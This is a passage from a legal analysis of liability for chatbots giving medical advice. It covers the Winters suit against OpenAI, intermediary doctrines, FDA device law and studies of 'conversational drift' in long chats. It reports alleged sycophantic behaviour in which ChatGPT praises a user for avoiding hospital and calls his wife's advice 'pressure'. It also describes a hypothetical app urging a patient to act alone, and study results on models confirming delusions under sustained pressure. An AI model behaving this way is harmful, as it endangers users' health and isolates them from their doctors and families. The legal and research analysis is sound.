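
In July 2026, a Florida pastor filed a suit in San Francisco over medical advice that a general chatbot gave him without a clinician involved. No court has tested the allegations. According to Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026), Scott Winters began using ChatGPT in June 2024 for questions about geography, politics and the Bible. In October he asked why part of his thigh went numb, and ChatGPT listed possible causes, explained when to seek medical attention and told him to consult a healthcare provider. When he asked about a prostate test in February 2025, it allegedly left out that advice and offered to help with a treatment plan.

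Winters's lawyers allege that these reminders became rarer as his conversations grew longer, and they include a graph of the decline. In June 2025 a dizzy spell forced him to stop mid-sermon. ChatGPT allegedly diagnosed dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that regulate functions such as blood pressure, and told him he was right to stay in his recliner. When he wrote that people at church thought he was crazy for not going to hospital, it called his choice "incredibly brave". On 13 July he nearly died from blood clots in both lungs, which his doctors attributed to lack of movement.

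The pattern resembles Mara's, but the evidence of drift is less clear. The complaint alleges that the reminders disappeared, yet it describes replies from June 2025 that mentioned a neurologist and "a skilled provider". Winters repeatedly asked whether ChatGPT was certain that he didn't need professional care, but a difference between its early and late answers would not by itself show that the length of the conversations was the cause. His symptoms worsened between January and July 2025, and OpenAI changed both GPT-4o and its memory feature in the same period. OpenAI can also point out that emergency staff examined him after the sermon and thought he was stable. His hospital doctors said that smaller clots might have caused his earlier symptoms, so the illness may have begun before ChatGPT told him to rest.

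Winters had seen several doctors, and his wife is a registered nurse. But no doctor had chosen ChatGPT for him, and the complaint alleges that his medical providers didn't know of the danger. The day after the embolism, when Winters wrote that his wife would make him attend the rehabilitation his doctors had recommended, ChatGPT allegedly described her advice as "pressure" that might not be safe for him. His wife and doctors could have protected him only by persuading him to trust them over the chatbot.

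OpenAI's spokesman said that ChatGPT "should never be used as a substitute for medical care", according to MDLinx's *Pastor says ChatGPT’s medical advice nearly killed him*. The complaint notes that in October 2025 OpenAI also prohibited people from using its products for personalised medical advice without a licensed professional's involvement. The spokesman's advice is sound, but neither it nor a rule in the terms of use would make the patient's doctor an intermediary. Anita Reyes's mother had signed a form releasing the state from liability, and Judge Wisdom held that she could not accept a risk nobody had told her about.

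ChatGPT had allegedly taken over much of the doctor's role. It had Winters's medical records and a stored profile of him, it suggested treatments, and at first it passed on the standard warning to see a professional. A human doctor who did these jobs badly would face a malpractice claim. Some evidence also suggests that chatbots do worst at knowing the patient. ArentFox Schiff's *AI in Health Care* describes a randomised Oxford Internet Institute study with over 1,200 participants. Chatbots diagnosed 94 per cent of cases correctly when researchers supplied the full clinical details, but people who consulted chatbots themselves chose the right course of action less than half the time, largely because they left out symptoms and the chatbots didn't ask about them.

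Without an intermediary, OpenAI owes Winters himself a duty to warn. According to the complaint, the only notice he saw was that ChatGPT could make mistakes and that he should check important information. That notice doesn't mention that medical reminders may fade. The *Himes* test would not necessarily apply either, because Groban adopted the prudent-person standard only for prescription drugs and devices. Winters, like Mara, could argue that jurors should consider what he himself would have done.

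The suit covers more than warnings. ArentFox Schiff counts eight claims, including defective design and practising medicine without a licence, and reports that the court has added the case to the coordinated ChatGPT proceeding. Winters also wants an order that would make ChatGPT end conversations automatically in medical emergencies. The Next Web's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT’s ‘dangerous’ medical advice* called the suit reportedly the first to claim that a general chatbot gave harmful medical advice, although Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* covers an earlier case, *Turner-Scott v. OpenAI*, that had already accused the company of unlicensed medical practice. Florida's separate suit also alleges dangerous medical advice, according to EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026).

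### A therapy chatbot on prescription

Suppose instead that a company sells a therapy chatbot only on prescription, with federal approval as a medical device, and that Mara's psychiatrist prescribes it. The company tells the psychiatrist in writing that the chatbot's safety advice becomes less reliable after about 200 messages. The psychiatrist knows Mara, chose the product and can repeat the warning to her. All three reasons for the doctrine appear to apply.

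With that warning, the psychiatrist can decide that the chatbot is unsuitable for someone who is unhappy with her medication, tell Mara to start a new thread every week, or see her more often. But if she never sees the transcript, she can't tell that the chatbot has begun to take Mara's side at message 200. Cornish's doctors could have examined her eyes for damage once they knew of the risk, but Mara's psychiatrist would depend on what Mara told her, and at message 390 the chatbot assured Mara that she need not tell anyone yet.

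A warning to the doctor was so valuable in Cornish's case because the harm built up slowly, but a slow build-up helps only if the doctor can observe it. A warning about drift should therefore come with a way to monitor the patient's conversations. The company could let the psychiatrist read them, but few clinicians have time for 400 messages per patient, and some patients would stop confiding in the chatbot. It might be better to send the psychiatrist an automatic alert and a short extract whenever a patient who has consented asks about changing her medication. With that alert, Mara's psychiatrist could have telephoned her at message 19.

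If the company provides no such access, it should have to warn Mara as well. The Restatement (Third) supports this because it requires a direct warning to patients when the manufacturer knows, or has reason to know, that clinicians won't be in a position to reduce the risk. *MacDonald* also supports this. A company has a weak argument that it relied on the prescriber to manage a danger if it designed the product so that the prescriber couldn't see it.

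Mara would still have to prove causation. If the company had failed to warn her psychiatrist, under *Himes* she could do so by showing that the psychiatrist would have repeated a proper warning and that a prudent patient would then have refused the chatbot. This should be easier than it was for Himes, since a therapy chatbot is a new treatment and human therapists are an established alternative. However, a warning about drift might lead a prudent patient to use the chatbot differently rather than refuse it, and the court didn't rule on that possibility. Groban did quote a Florida federal court's remark that a better warning might prevent an injury by leading a doctor to reduce the dose. Limiting the length of each thread is a reasonable equivalent to reducing the dose.

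A company might also want prescription status to avoid strict liability for its chatbot's design. In *Brown v. Superior Court* (1988), the Supreme Court of California exempted prescription drugs from strict liability for their design, and lower courts later extended the exemption to some implanted devices. If a court extended it to software, Mara would lose the design claim that suits her case best. That extension would be hard to justify for a chatbot whose prescriber couldn't observe it in use.

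### A tool that the clinician uses

The doctrine works better when the clinician, rather than the patient, uses the chatbot. A psychiatrist might use one to summarise notes or compare treatments for Mara, who never sees the program. The psychiatrist reads every reply, can check it against her training and decides what reaches Mara, so she is the person best able to act on a warning.

The psychiatrist's expertise protects Mara from wrong medical facts, but it doesn't help the psychiatrist notice drift. If she discusses Mara in one thread for two months, the chatbot's answers may shift toward her first diagnosis, just as the app's answers shifted toward Mara's views. Like Mara, she has no fresh conversation to compare them with. Doctors may be especially slow to question a program that keeps confirming their judgment. The developer should therefore tell her specifically to ask important questions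 again in a new thread, without mentioning the answer she expects.

A psychiatrist who received that instruction and ignored it would be an obvious defendant. ArentFox Schiff warns that clinicians who "rubber stamp" a program's assessments may be liable for negligence, and that institutions which approve such tools take on a duty to supervise them. If the developer gave no adequate warning, it would not necessarily escape liability because the psychiatrist was careless, and a jury might have to divide the damages between the two. The court in *Himes* did not decide how a doctor's failure to read a manufacturer's warnings affects the patient's claim.

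### When the intermediary is another company

The developer of the model in Mara's app might argue that it sold the model to a company that knew all about chatbots, and that this company should have warned her. California calls this the sophisticated intermediary rule. It is separate from the learned intermediary doctrine and applies to ordinary products.

The leading case is *Webb v. Special Electric Co.* (2016). Special Electric supplied asbestos to Johns-Manville, which made it into pipes. William Webb handled the pipes at a warehouse and developed a cancer that asbestos causes. The Supreme Court of California held that a supplier can meet its duty to warn the eventual users if it satisfies two conditions. It must warn its buyer, or sell to a buyer that it knows is aware, or should be aware, of the specific danger. It must also actually and reasonably rely on the buyer to warn those users.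 Whether that reliance is reasonable depends on how grave the risk is, how likely the buyer is to pass the warning on, and whether the supplier could have warned the users directly.

Special Electric lost even though Johns-Manville was one of the most experienced asbestos companies in the country. Johns-Manville knew that asbestos was dangerous, but there was no evidence that it knew how much more dangerous the type Special Electric supplied was, or that Special Electric had relied on Johns-Manville to warn anyone.

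This is a serious problem for the developer of Mara's model. Every app company knows that chatbots make mistakes. Few could know that this model gives dangerous answers about medication in 1 per cent of new chats and 60 per cent of the time at the end of a thread like Mara's, to borrow the invented figures from her experts' test. A sentence in the documentation saying that quality may vary in long conversations would not tell them either. To rely on *Webb*, the developer should have to disclose at least:

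- how often the model breaks its safety rules at different conversation lengths, with separate figures for medical questions and crises
- the longest conversations it tested, and whether memory was on
- the conditions that make drift worse, such as emotional subjects
- which measures reduce it, and by how much, so that the deployer can choose between limiting threads and checking replies
- new figures whenever an update changes the results.

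The developer would also need a reason to think that the deployer would act on this information. A contract could require the deployer to show users an alert or limit the length of threads. Wisdom relied on an earlier vaccine case that similarly allowed a manufacturer to oblige its buyer to give the warning. But a deployer that earns more from longer conversations has a motive to make the alert easy to miss, so a careful developer would check the app from time to time. If the developer learned that Mara's deployer had never shown the alert, it could no longer reasonably rely on the contract.

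There is a good case for letting the developer use this defence when it has done all that. The deployer designs the screen, decides whether threads can run forever and may be the only company that can read them. A developer with thousands of business customers can't easily warn Mara, whose name it may not know. But the defence would defeat only the claim that the developer failed to warn her. She could still argue that the model's design was defective.

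The developer might answer that claim with the component parts doctrine. A company that makes a sound part for many uses generally isn't liable just because another company built the part into a dangerous product. The maker of an ordinary electric motor, for example, shouldn't have to study every machine that contains one. The developer would argue that its model is a general-purpose part and that the deployer made it dangerous by adding memory and a conversation thread that never ends.

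The doctrine doesn't protect the maker of a part that is itself defective. Experts could test for a defect by running Mara's thread through the same model without the deployer's instructions or features. If the dangerous answer appeared just as often, the fault would lie in the model. If it appeared only with the deployer's instruction never to contradict a user, the developer would have a much better defence, unless it had helped write that instruction and so had substantially participated in building the app.

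Disclosure also matters here. If a manufacturer states that a bolt holds one tonne, a builder who hangs three tonnes from it can't call the bolt defective. A developer might likewise sell a model as reliable for 50 messages and tell deployers to start a new thread after that. Mara's deployer, which let her thread run to 400 messages, would then be in the builder's position. But the limit would have to be genuine. A developer that advertised the same model for companion apps, where people talk for months, could hardly blame a deployer for using it that way.

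The developer faces another difficulty in California. In *Ramos v. Brenntag Specialties* (2016), the state's Supreme Court refused to apply the component parts doctrine to suppliers of materials that allegedly injured a foundry worker directly while his employer was using them as intended. A model's replies usually reach the user unchanged, so Mara could argue that the developer's component hurt her directly. Neither defence is much use to OpenAI in the ChatGPT cases, because it both trained the model and offered it to the public.

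### Parents and schools

Companies whose chatbots harm teenagers may argue that a parent was the intermediary, because parents know their children well and can pass on a warning. But the court in *Reyes* treated Anita's parents as the people to warn on her behalf because she was a baby, not as experts standing between her and the manufacturer. A 15-year-old may choose a chatbot without asking anyone and talk to it in private. Adam Raine's parents allege that ChatGPT discouraged him from letting his family find out what he was planning. If that is true, a warning to them would have had to work despite that advice.

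If a company let parents link their accounts to a child's, limit the length of conversations and receive alerts about signs of danger, it would be fair to expect them to respond to those alerts. But they still wouldn't be learned intermediaries, because most parents can't judge whether a sympathetic reply is harmless or the start of a decline. And if parents read every conversation, a frightened child might move to another app.

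A school that buys a tutoring chatbot is a stronger candidate for learned intermediary, because it chooses the product, controls the accounts and may be able to see the logs. It might qualify under *Webb* if the company gave it figures on long conversations and it had staff who understood them. But a teacher with 150 pupils can't make an individual judgment about each one's use of the chatbot. The nurse in Anita Reyes's clinic, who had at least read the warning, couldn't make one about each child in the queue either. A company that wants a school to deliver its warnings should have to make sure they reach the pupils and their parents.

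## What medical device law teaches about products that fail over time

Drug law relies mainly on a clinician to notice an injury that builds up slowly. Medical device law also makes the manufacturer keep looking for such injuries for as long as people use the product. Some patient advocates want the same rules for therapy chatbots and for companion chatbots, which act as a friend or partner.

In November 2025, Sneha Dave of the patient group Generation Patient told advisers to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that companion chatbots often serve as mental health support without evidence that they are safe or effective. FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) records that she asked the agency to regulate them as medical devices.

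Courts have also long dealt with medical devices whose danger depends on how long someone uses them. In *Bigler-Engler v. Breg, Inc.* (2017), a patient suffered severe skin injuries after prolonged use of a cold-therapy machine, which does little harm in a short session. According to Justia, jurors awarded $7 million in punitive damages against the manufacturer and $500,000 against the prescribing doctor, but a California appeals court reversed part of the judgment because the evidence did not support several claims.

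A test before sale can easily miss a danger that develops over time. *FDA seeks industry feedback on AI medical device safety monitoring* (Law, 2025) reports that the FDA has made a similar point about AI devices. The agency says fixed benchmarks give a baseline but aren't designed to predict how a device will behave in changing real-world conditions.

### When software counts as a device

Whether a product is legally a medical device depends on its purpose. FDA's *Executive Summary for the Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025) explains that a device is a product intended for uses such as the "cure, mitigation, treatment, or prevention of disease". Congress excluded software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease. The same language model could therefore be a device in an app intended to treat depression but an ordinary consumer product in an app intended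 to help people relax. The FDA also chooses not to enforce its rules against some low-risk devices, such as an app that teaches psychiatric patients a coping "skill of the day".

Most chatbot companies disclaim any medical purpose, as Mara's app did in its sign-up notice. Such a notice helps the company but doesn't settle the product's intended use, because the FDA can also infer that from the product's design and how the company distributes it. A deployer would have trouble relying on the notice if it advertised in depression forums and built the app to keep a list of each user's medications.

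If the only evidence is that users like Mara mention their pills, the company has the better argument. A kitchen scale doesn't become a medical device because some people weigh their medicine on it. Mara's general-purpose app probably isn't a device under current law.

Diana Zuckerman, who heads a health research centre, told the FDA's advisers that the line between wellness and treatment is flawed because a vulnerable user may quickly go from a mild problem to a crisis. Mara's conversation followed roughly that course, and nobody reclassified the app at message 389. Even without proving that the app is a device, her lawyers can bring an ordinary product case and point to device manufacturers that track injuries after sale as evidence that a careful developer could have done the same. A company that keeps its app outside the device definition also gives up a valuable defence, because it can't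 claim that federal review of the app blocks her lawsuit.

### The November 2025 meeting and what followed

The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, met on 6 November 2025 to discuss generative AI devices for mental health. Its chair, Ami Bhatt, said at the start that the meeting would not focus on broadly available chatbots. By then, the FDA had authorised more than 1,200 AI devices, but none of them used generative AI for mental health.

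The committee discussed a hypothetical chatbot that doctors would prescribe to adults with major depression who were not in therapy. Members thought it could give more people access to treatment, but they also saw risks in prolonged use. FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) lists their suggestions that the label warn against overuse, that the manufacturer collect data on trends over time, and that the prescriber be able to get information about the patient's use. Members were much more worried about a version sold without a prescription, particularly one that diagnosed depression by itself.

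They did not settle who should be responsible for the harm. Nicholas Jacobson, whose team at Dartmouth built a therapy chatbot called Therabot, said that developers should be primarily accountable when a tool directly causes harm, though misuse by others complicates matters. Andrew Trister of the health technology company Verily said that in practice deployers usually bear the liability. Groups representing healthcare providers have since taken a position close to Jacobson's, asking the FDA to make technology companies responsible on the grounds that they are best equipped to evaluate their own tools (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*).

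In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on all kinds of generative AI devices. It would rate risk by how independently the software acts and how much harm a wrong answer could do. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the paper includes a question about chatbots that become more directive during a conversation, which is close to conversational drift. In message 20, the app informed Mara of a danger and sent her to her doctor, but in message 390 it encouraged her to act. The app had become riskier on the FDA's scale even though nobody had changed its code.

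Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) also reports the FDA's view that adding "talk to your doctor" may not make an answer less directive. If so, the developer could not have fixed message 390 by adding that sentence.

None of this is binding, and the paper does not say which chatbots are devices. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) warns that formal policy could be months or years away. The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. One of them, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), asked the agency not to apply the word "device" to software outside the statutory definition.

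The FDA appears not to have authorised any therapy chatbot built on generative AI. Moen (2026), in *Is AI therapy FDA-approved?*, a status page from an app maker, counted 1,614 AI devices on the agency's list in September, none of which used generative AI for a mental health condition. The FDA cleared Motivista, a prescription app for some symptoms of schizophrenia, in July, but it isn't a conversational AI. Yesil Science's *FDA bypasses authorization for generative AI devices* (2026) reports a federal programme that lets medical AI reach patients before its makers have proved it safe. If that is right, companies in the programme would have no approval to rely on in court.

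### How each route to market affects a lawsuit

Federal law can displace, or "preempt", state-law claims. The device statute bars states from imposing safety requirements "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones, and the Supreme Court treats the duties behind a damages award as state requirements. A manufacturer's protection therefore depends on what the FDA required of its product, which depends on how the product reached the market.

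Lora Lohr's Medtronic pacemaker, implanted in 1987, failed at the end of 1990. Her doctor blamed the lead, the wire that carries the signal to the heart. The FDA had cleared the device through 510(k), a process in which a manufacturer shows that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court let her claims proceed. The FDA had compared her pacemaker with an older one but had not required any particular design, so a state jury could still find the design unsafe.

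Charles Riegel's case ended differently. In 1996 a Medtronic balloon catheter burst in his artery after his doctor inflated it beyond its labeled pressure limit. This device had premarket approval, the route for high-risk devices, in which the FDA examines the safety and effectiveness of the device itself. The manufacturer then needs the agency's permission for design changes that affect safety. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Court held that federal law barred claims that the approved design or label should have been different. It allowed only "parallel" claims, in which the manufacturer broke a federal requirement that matches its duty under state law.

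Whether a device enters the market through 510(k) clearance or premarket approval can affect whether injured patients get to a jury, as happened with two implants that deteriorated in the body. DePuy's ASR hip had 510(k) clearance, and its metal surfaces shed debris as patients moved. DePuy recalled the hip in 2010 after a British registry found that surgeons had replaced about one in eight within five years. In 2013 a Los Angeles jury awarded Loren Kransky $8.3 million because the hip's design was defective, though it rejected his claim about warnings. Medtronic's Sprint Fidelis leads, which connected defibrillators to the heart, could fracture after months or years and cause needless shocks. The FDA had given the leads premarket approval, and in 2010 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of patients' claims before any jury heard them.

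Suppose Mara's psychiatrist had prescribed a therapy chatbot. If it had reached the market through 510(k), she could bring nearly the same design claim as against an unregulated app. If it had premarket approval, a court would probably dismiss her claim that the developer should have trained the model on long conversations, because that would require a different design from the one the FDA approved. She would instead have to prove that the developer broke a federal requirement, for example by releasing an update without permission.

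The first therapy chatbots may well take a third route, De Novo classification, which is for new kinds of device with low to moderate risk. The FDA reviews their safety and can set "special controls", such as a particular clinical test. A developer could argue that these controls are the kind of specific federal requirements that were missing in *Lohr*. The Supreme Court hasn't decided the point, and much may depend on how the FDA words the control. If the control required tests of 50-message conversations, the developer could say that Mara's lawyers were trying to add to that requirement by demanding tests of 400-message ones. The developer's argument would be weaker if the control were only a general instruction to validate the software.

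Prescription drugs follow a different rule. Diana Levine, a musician, lost part of her arm to gangrene after a clinic injected an anti-nausea drug by a risky method. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court upheld her award against the manufacturer, Wyeth, even though the FDA had approved the drug's label. The drug statute has no preemption clause like the one for devices, and Wyeth could have strengthened its warning without waiting for the FDA. The Court said a manufacturer is responsible for its label "at all times". It would have found preemption only on clear evidence that the FDA would have rejected the stronger warning.

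*Levine* is a better model for drift, because a developer will often learn how its chatbot behaves in long conversations only after approval, and can add a warning within hours. But courts can't simply apply it to devices. In the Sprint Fidelis case, the appeals court held that even if federal rules allowed Medtronic to add a warning, a state-law duty to add one would still be an extra requirement. Congress would have to amend the device statute to give Mara the rule that helped Levine.

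### A software fault that the maker knew about

*Singh v. Edwards Lifesciences Corp* (Grosse, 2009), a Washington appeals court opinion, describes what can happen when a manufacturer knows about a software fault and waits to act. Paramjit Singh had heart bypass surgery in October 2004. A heart monitor made by Edwards malfunctioned and overheated the catheter in his heart, which burned his heart so badly that he needed a transplant.

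Edwards's principal software designer had described the bug in a 1998 memo. Abandoned code that the company had never deleted could turn off the monitor's safeguards. In 2002 a catheter caught fire during an operation in Japan, just after doctors had taken it out of the patient. Edwards still did not warn hospitals or recall the monitors. It removed the code only when a monitor came in for repair. Singh's hospital had eleven monitors, three of them already repaired, but his surgeons used one that had never needed repair. Edwards recalled the monitors in 2006, after an extensive FDA investigation.

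Edwards admitted liability for Singh's injuries but argued that the hospital shared the blame for using a defective cable. The jury put 99.9 per cent of the fault on Edwards and awarded the family $31.75 million, plus $8.35 million in punitive damages for Singh. According to HeraldNet's *Jury's $40 million award stands in cooked-heart case*, the trial judge said that Edwards "chose to cross their fingers and roll the dice". The appeals court affirmed.

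The case resembles drift in what Edwards did once it knew about the bug. A developer that discovered dangerous answers in very long threads, and protected only threads that began after its next update, would leave Mara, like Singh's hospital, with an unrepaired product and no warning. The bug didn't grow worse with use, however, and Edwards's admission meant that the jury never had to decide whether the software was defective.

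### Reports, recalls and change plans for a model that drifts

Device manufacturers must report to the FDA, usually within 30 days, when they learn that a device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. They must also report a malfunction that would be likely to cause or contribute to one if it happened again. Under that rule, message 390 could be reportable even if Mara had ignored it. A useful report would give the model version, the length of the thread, whether memory was on, and how the model answers the same question in a new chat.

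Developers have difficulty finding out about these injuries. Mara's hospital may never learn about the chatbot, and the developer may see only that she stopped writing. Doctors and patients can report device injuries to the FDA but don't have to. A developer that waited for complaints would miss many cases, so it would also need to look for warning signs in conversations, with safeguards for privacy.

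Routine sampling could miss the problem too. Suppose reviewers check 1,000 random answers to medication questions each month, and ten come from very long threads. The invented rates in Mara's case were 1 per cent dangerous answers in new chats and 60 per cent in long threads. At those rates, reviewers would expect about ten dangerous answers among the 990 from ordinary chats and six among the ten from long threads. The overall rate of 1.6 per cent would not show that most of the answers from long threads were dangerous. When the FDA's advisers recommended monitoring for "performance drift", they were mainly concerned with updates that change a device over months. A developer has to sort its results by conversation length to see the change within a single thread.

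A recall can mean correcting a product where it is, without anyone returning it. OpenAI's withdrawal of its sycophantic GPT-4o update was much like a recall. If a model drifts, restoring an older version might not be enough, because that version would continue threads already full of agreeable replies. The developer might also have to restart those threads, clear some stored memories and cap the length of new threads. It should also contact people who had already received dangerous advice, because a silent repair the day after message 390 would not help someone who had stopped taking her pills the night before.

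Device law also lets the FDA approve planned updates in advance. In a predetermined change control plan, the manufacturer describes future changes and how it will test them. A plan for a therapy chatbot might let the developer replace the model with one retrained to recognise crises better, but only if the new version did no worse than the old one in new chats and at the end of saved conversations of 50, 200 and 400 messages. Some of those conversations should begin with the old version, to imitate an update in the middle of a conversation.

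Hall Render notes that developers may find changes to generative AI hard to specify in advance. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) raises the deeper problem that current quality rules call for new checks after a design change, but a generative AI device may drift even if its design doesn't change. Mara's model could have stayed the same for ten weeks, so a change plan would need to require checks in other cases too, such as when users' conversations become longer than those the developer tested. A deployer that licenses its model from another company would also need a contract requiring notice of updates, because the FDA's paper would keep the deployer responsible for the finished device.

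### Approval based on short tests

Stricter regulation could leave injured users worse off. Michael Abrams of Public Citizen, a consumer group, warned the FDA's advisers that companies might shield themselves behind an authorisation, and urged the agency to examine drift before approval. If a developer won premarket approval using thousands of single questions and a few ten-message chats, and the FDA never asked about longer ones, Mara probably couldn't argue after *Riegel* that the design was defective at message 390. She also couldn't claim that the developer had misled the agency about long conversations, because the Supreme Court barred state claims for fraud on the FDA in *Buckman v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001).

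This is a strong objection to premarket approval but a weaker one to device regulation in general, since most devices reach the market by other routes. It is awkward for advocates such as Zuckerman, who wanted the FDA to require randomised trials through De Novo or premarket approval. Premarket approval is the more demanding of the two, but it also gives the company the most protection from suits. The FDA's idea of accepting more uncertainty at approval in return for better monitoring would worsen the problem, because the company would be protected from the first day but the evidence would come later. Lenz notes that the agency has been reluctant to make that trade in the past.

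The FDA could reduce the danger by approving a chatbot only for conversations no longer than those in the tests. If the approval required the developer to end each conversation at 50 messages, a developer that let Mara reach 400 would have violated a federal requirement, and she could bring a parallel claim. The company's protection would then depend on how long the tested conversations were.

Monitoring duties can also support parallel claims. About five years after Richard Stengel received a Medtronic pump that delivered pain medicine to his spine, a mass at the tip of its catheter left him paralysed. In *Stengel v. Medtronic* (2013), a federal appeals court let him claim that Medtronic had failed to report similar injuries to the FDA. Arizona's highest court later held that state law imposes no duty to report to the FDA, but a California appeals court accepted a similar claim in *Coleman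 v. Medtronic* (2014). Mara could use that theory if her developer had concealed earlier injuries. She would still have to prove that a report to the FDA would have led to a warning or a repair before message 390.

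## Whether drift can be measured and prevented at a reasonable cost

Mara's design claim is strong if her developer could have cheaply kept the chatbot as careful at message 390 as it was at message 20, but weak if no developer could have done so. Researchers know a good deal about measuring drift but less about the cost of preventing it.

### Measuring drift

*The Slow Drift of Support* tested DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-3 on 50 invented patients, in conversations of up to 20 rounds. Another model, GPT-5.2, wrote the patients' messages and judged the replies. It ended a conversation as soon as the chatbot crossed a line the researchers had set for that patient. When the patient followed a script that slowly became more demanding, the chatbots crossed the line in 87 per cent of conversations, after 9.2 rounds on average. When the patient adapted to each reply and pressed on any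 weakness, they crossed it about as often, but after 4.6 rounds on average.

Plaintiffs should be careful with those percentages. About half of the failures were guarantees such as "You will definitely be fine", and direct medical advice, the problem in message 390, was fairly rare. The study also can't separate the effects of length and pressure, because the later rounds of the script were also harder. Failures came sooner with the adaptive patient, which suggests that pressure mattered a great deal.

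Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*, applied more uniform pressure. They gave 17 models multiple-choice medical questions and revealed the options gradually. Each model first chose between two answers. Each later turn added another wrong answer and asked the model to keep its choice or switch. On questions from the American medical licensing exam, average accuracy was 57 per cent when the models saw all the options at once and 41 per cent when the options were revealed gradually. GPT-5.2 lost only 0.8 to 2.5 percentage points across the three sets of questions.

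The model did much worse when the researchers removed the right answer, so that it had to keep choosing "none of the above". It did so to the end of the conversation on 70 per cent of the licensing questions and 49 per cent of each of the other two sets. Those rates are 21 to 35 percentage points below its ordinary accuracy, though part of the gap may be because rejecting every option is harder than recognising the right one. This test is more relevant to Mara's case, in which she kept suggesting that her doctor was wrong and the chatbot needed to keep declining to agree. But the test conversations lasted only a few turns and had no emotional content.

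*Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (Salmani and Lewis, 2026) tested three openly downloadable models in much longer conversations with a persistent adversarial user. The models gave safe responses 85 to 100 per cent of the time at the start, but only 15 to 44 per cent of the time after about a hundred messages.

Mara's experts would want to replay her conversation, and Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) did something similar with real conversations in *DelusionEval*. They collected transcripts from 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm while using chatbots. They cut each transcript off at a user message and had a current model write the next reply, varying how much of the earlier conversation it received. When users had expressed suicidal thoughts, replies failed to discourage self-harm 30.0 per cent of the time with a short history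 and 41.1 per cent of the time with 350 more messages.

That is good evidence that length matters in real conversations, although the longer histories could come only from conversations that had already run that long, and those may have differed in other ways. The increase is also far smaller than the invented jump from 1 to 60 per cent in Mara's case, so lawyers who replay a real log should expect a smaller increase than hers.

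### Simulated users and real ones

Most tests of drift use a language model to write the user's messages, because researchers can't ethically put distressed people through hundreds of risky conversations. Studies of customer-service tasks show that this can distort results. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that an AI agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people. The simulated users were too cooperative and too alike, and rarely showed realistic frustration, which made the agents look better than they did with real people.

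Mental health tests may instead make a chatbot look worse than it would with most users, because researchers often instruct the simulated patient to keep pushing. Nobody has settled whether they do. *SimAI* (2026), which describes a method for simulating vulnerable users, leaves checking such findings against experts' role-play and real conversations to future work.

Simulations are better for comparing two designs under the same conditions than for estimating how often real users come to harm. A developer could make that estimate from its own logs of real conversations.

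A test can also misrepresent the product. Researchers usually test a model through its API, the interface that programmers use, rather than the app. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) ran 56 conversations of 20 turns, half of them by pasting messages into ChatGPT by hand. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much flattery, escalation and similar behaviour through the API as in the app. With GPT-5, the difference was smaller and went the other way. When the researchers tested the same API model two months apart, its behaviour reversed completely. An expert who tested GPT-4o only through the API might therefore exaggerate the plaintiff's case, and one who tested it two months late might describe behaviour the plaintiff never encountered.

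### Evidence that safer models are possible

Some models resist this kind of failure much better than others. *Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) simulated 16-turn conversations between six models and users in growing distress, with two versions of each user, one with a delusion and one without. When the user was deluded, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 confirmed the delusion in fewer than 5 per cent of turns, while the four openly downloadable models did so in 41 to 61 per cent. A developer would therefore have trouble arguing that every language model must confirm delusions this often.

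It is harder to establish what was possible in early 2025. On the transcripts that Moore and colleagues replayed, GPT-5.4 endorsed delusions or showed related behaviour in 16 per cent of replies, against about 50 per cent for GPT-4o. But GPT-5.4 came out after the harm alleged in most of the current suits. GPT-4 Turbo is a more useful comparison for plaintiffs because it is older than GPT-4o and had a rate of 32 per cent. They could argue that OpenAI replaced a safer model with a more dangerous one. OpenAI could answer that GPT-4 Turbo was hardly a safe alternative, since it discouraged self-harm or violence in only 13 per cent of the relevant replies.

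The speed of OpenAI's later improvements also helps plaintiffs. On a test of more than 1,000 difficult mental health conversations, OpenAI found that its August 2025 version of GPT-5 met the company's standards 27 per cent of the time and the October version 92 per cent. OpenAI wrote both the test and the standards, and work on the update took longer than the time between the two versions. Still, a developer that can make such a change in one update will struggle to argue that it was impractical.

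Cheap fixes don't always work. Aquilina and colleagues had models assess the user's distress before each reply. This made conversations safer when the user had no delusion, but not when the user had one. Having the model check for delusions and then draft advice to itself on how to respond helped more, though the weaker models didn't check reliably. *AI Psychosis* (2026) reports that escalation fell substantially when researchers gave the model a running score of the user's delusional language. A plaintiff who proposes an extra instruction or a monitor should test it on the model in question before trial.

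### Safety summaries and training on context

In May 2026, OpenAI announced that it had trained ChatGPT to consider earlier warning signs when interpreting a request, and had added safety summaries that carry those signs into later chats. In its tests of long single conversations, safe responses increased by 50 per cent in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16 per cent in cases of harm to others. In tests across separate conversations, safe responses from GPT-5.5 Instant increased by 39 per cent for suicide and self-harm and by 52 per cent for harm to others.

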